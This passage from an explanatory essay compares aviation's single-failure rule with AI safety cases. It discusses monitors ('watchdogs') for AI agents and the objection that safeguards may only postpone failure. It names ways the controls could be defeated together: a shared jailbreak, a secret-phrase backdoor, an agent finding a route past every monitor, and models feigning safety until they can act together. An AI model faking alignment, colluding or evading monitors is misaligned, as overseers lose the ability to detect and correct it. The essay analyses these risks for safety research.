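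This is the airliner's single-failure rule applied to AI, and it has the same weakness. Clymer and colleagues list several causes that could defeat the agent and its watchdogs together:

- Similar training data could lead the watchdogs to make the same mistakes.
- The agent could find a strategy that gets past all of them.
- One jailbreak could affect every model.
- Somebody could have trained the models to misbehave when they see a secret phrase.
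- The models could pretend to be safe and wait for a chance to act together.

Clymer and colleagues suggest remedies for the first four, such as training the watchdogs on different data. Models that pretend to be safe are harder to rule out, and some methods for doing so would probably need years more research. They also call the list "illustrative, and likely incomplete", so the developer is forecasting again. As with aircraft, the list of shared causes may be shorter than the list of everything that could make one model misbehave. But aircraft engineers can walk through a tail section and see which pipes run side by side, while the links between two models may lie in billions of numbers that nobody can inspect this way.

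Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, could also remove several layers of protection at once. Clymer and colleagues note that the controls work only if the developer keeps the weights secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the controls.

Clymer and colleagues think developers can easily check whether watchdogs make independent mistakes. That is plausible for common mistakes, but checking rare ones would require a very long test. Suppose two watchdogs each miss one dangerous action in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same action only once in a million, and testers would need several million realistic dangerous actions to confirm this. An agent looking for a way past both watchdogs also would not choose its actions at random.

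Staged deployment can help with part of the problem. If developers expand a system's use in small steps, they may notice independent failures becoming more common before several happen at once. But Clymer and colleagues warn that correlated failures could be catastrophic without any such early sign, for example if AIs behaved well until they could act together. They largely agree with Byrnes on this point.

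In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before developers continue frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models. Clymer and colleagues mainly discuss safety cases for a later decision, whether to deploy a model. Requiring a safety case earlier makes sense if a model could do harm during training, but it takes more forecasting because the developer has to argue that a model is safe before it fully exists.

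### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne raise a different objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024). They compare AI development to a climb in which the climber is bound to fall. Equipment that delays the fall lets the climber get higher first, so the fall is worse. They argue that safeguards that only postpone an AI failure may likewise let it happen when the systems are more powerful.

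The argument's three premises are that AI systems will eventually fail, that a more powerful system will do more harm when it fails, and that safeguards let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three are true, some safety work does more harm than good.

Eventual failure is certain if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, but the risk may keep falling. Suppose it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, slightly slower than the risk of dying on an airline flight has fallen. The chance of a failure ever happening is then about 14 percent. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that safeguards depend on weak points such as the people who write and run them, so the risk can't fall indefinitely. They may be right, but a risk that levels off at one in a million a year would leave a great deal of time to address it in other ways.

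The premise about power is plausible, since a system that controls more can damage more, just as a larger airliner kills more people when it crashes. But the harm also depends on the protections around the system. A capable model that can act only through a narrow, well-guarded connection might do less harm than a weaker one with access to everything.

The premise about safeguards is probably true in many cases. Few people would have flown in large jets if flying had stayed as dangerous as it was in 1929, and companies can sell more powerful AI if customers believe it is safe. But some safeguards slow development, such as a rule that developers must pause a training run after a failure until they can explain it. It is also unclear whether developers without safeguards would stop after an early accident.

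The objection is strongest against protections that hide failures. If a filter blocks a model's dangerous outputs and nobody examines them, the developer may build a stronger model with the same flaw. Aircraft regulators dealt with a similar danger by requiring manufacturers to limit how long a broken backup could go unnoticed. An AI developer could treat every blocked output as a fault in the model and find its cause before training a larger one.
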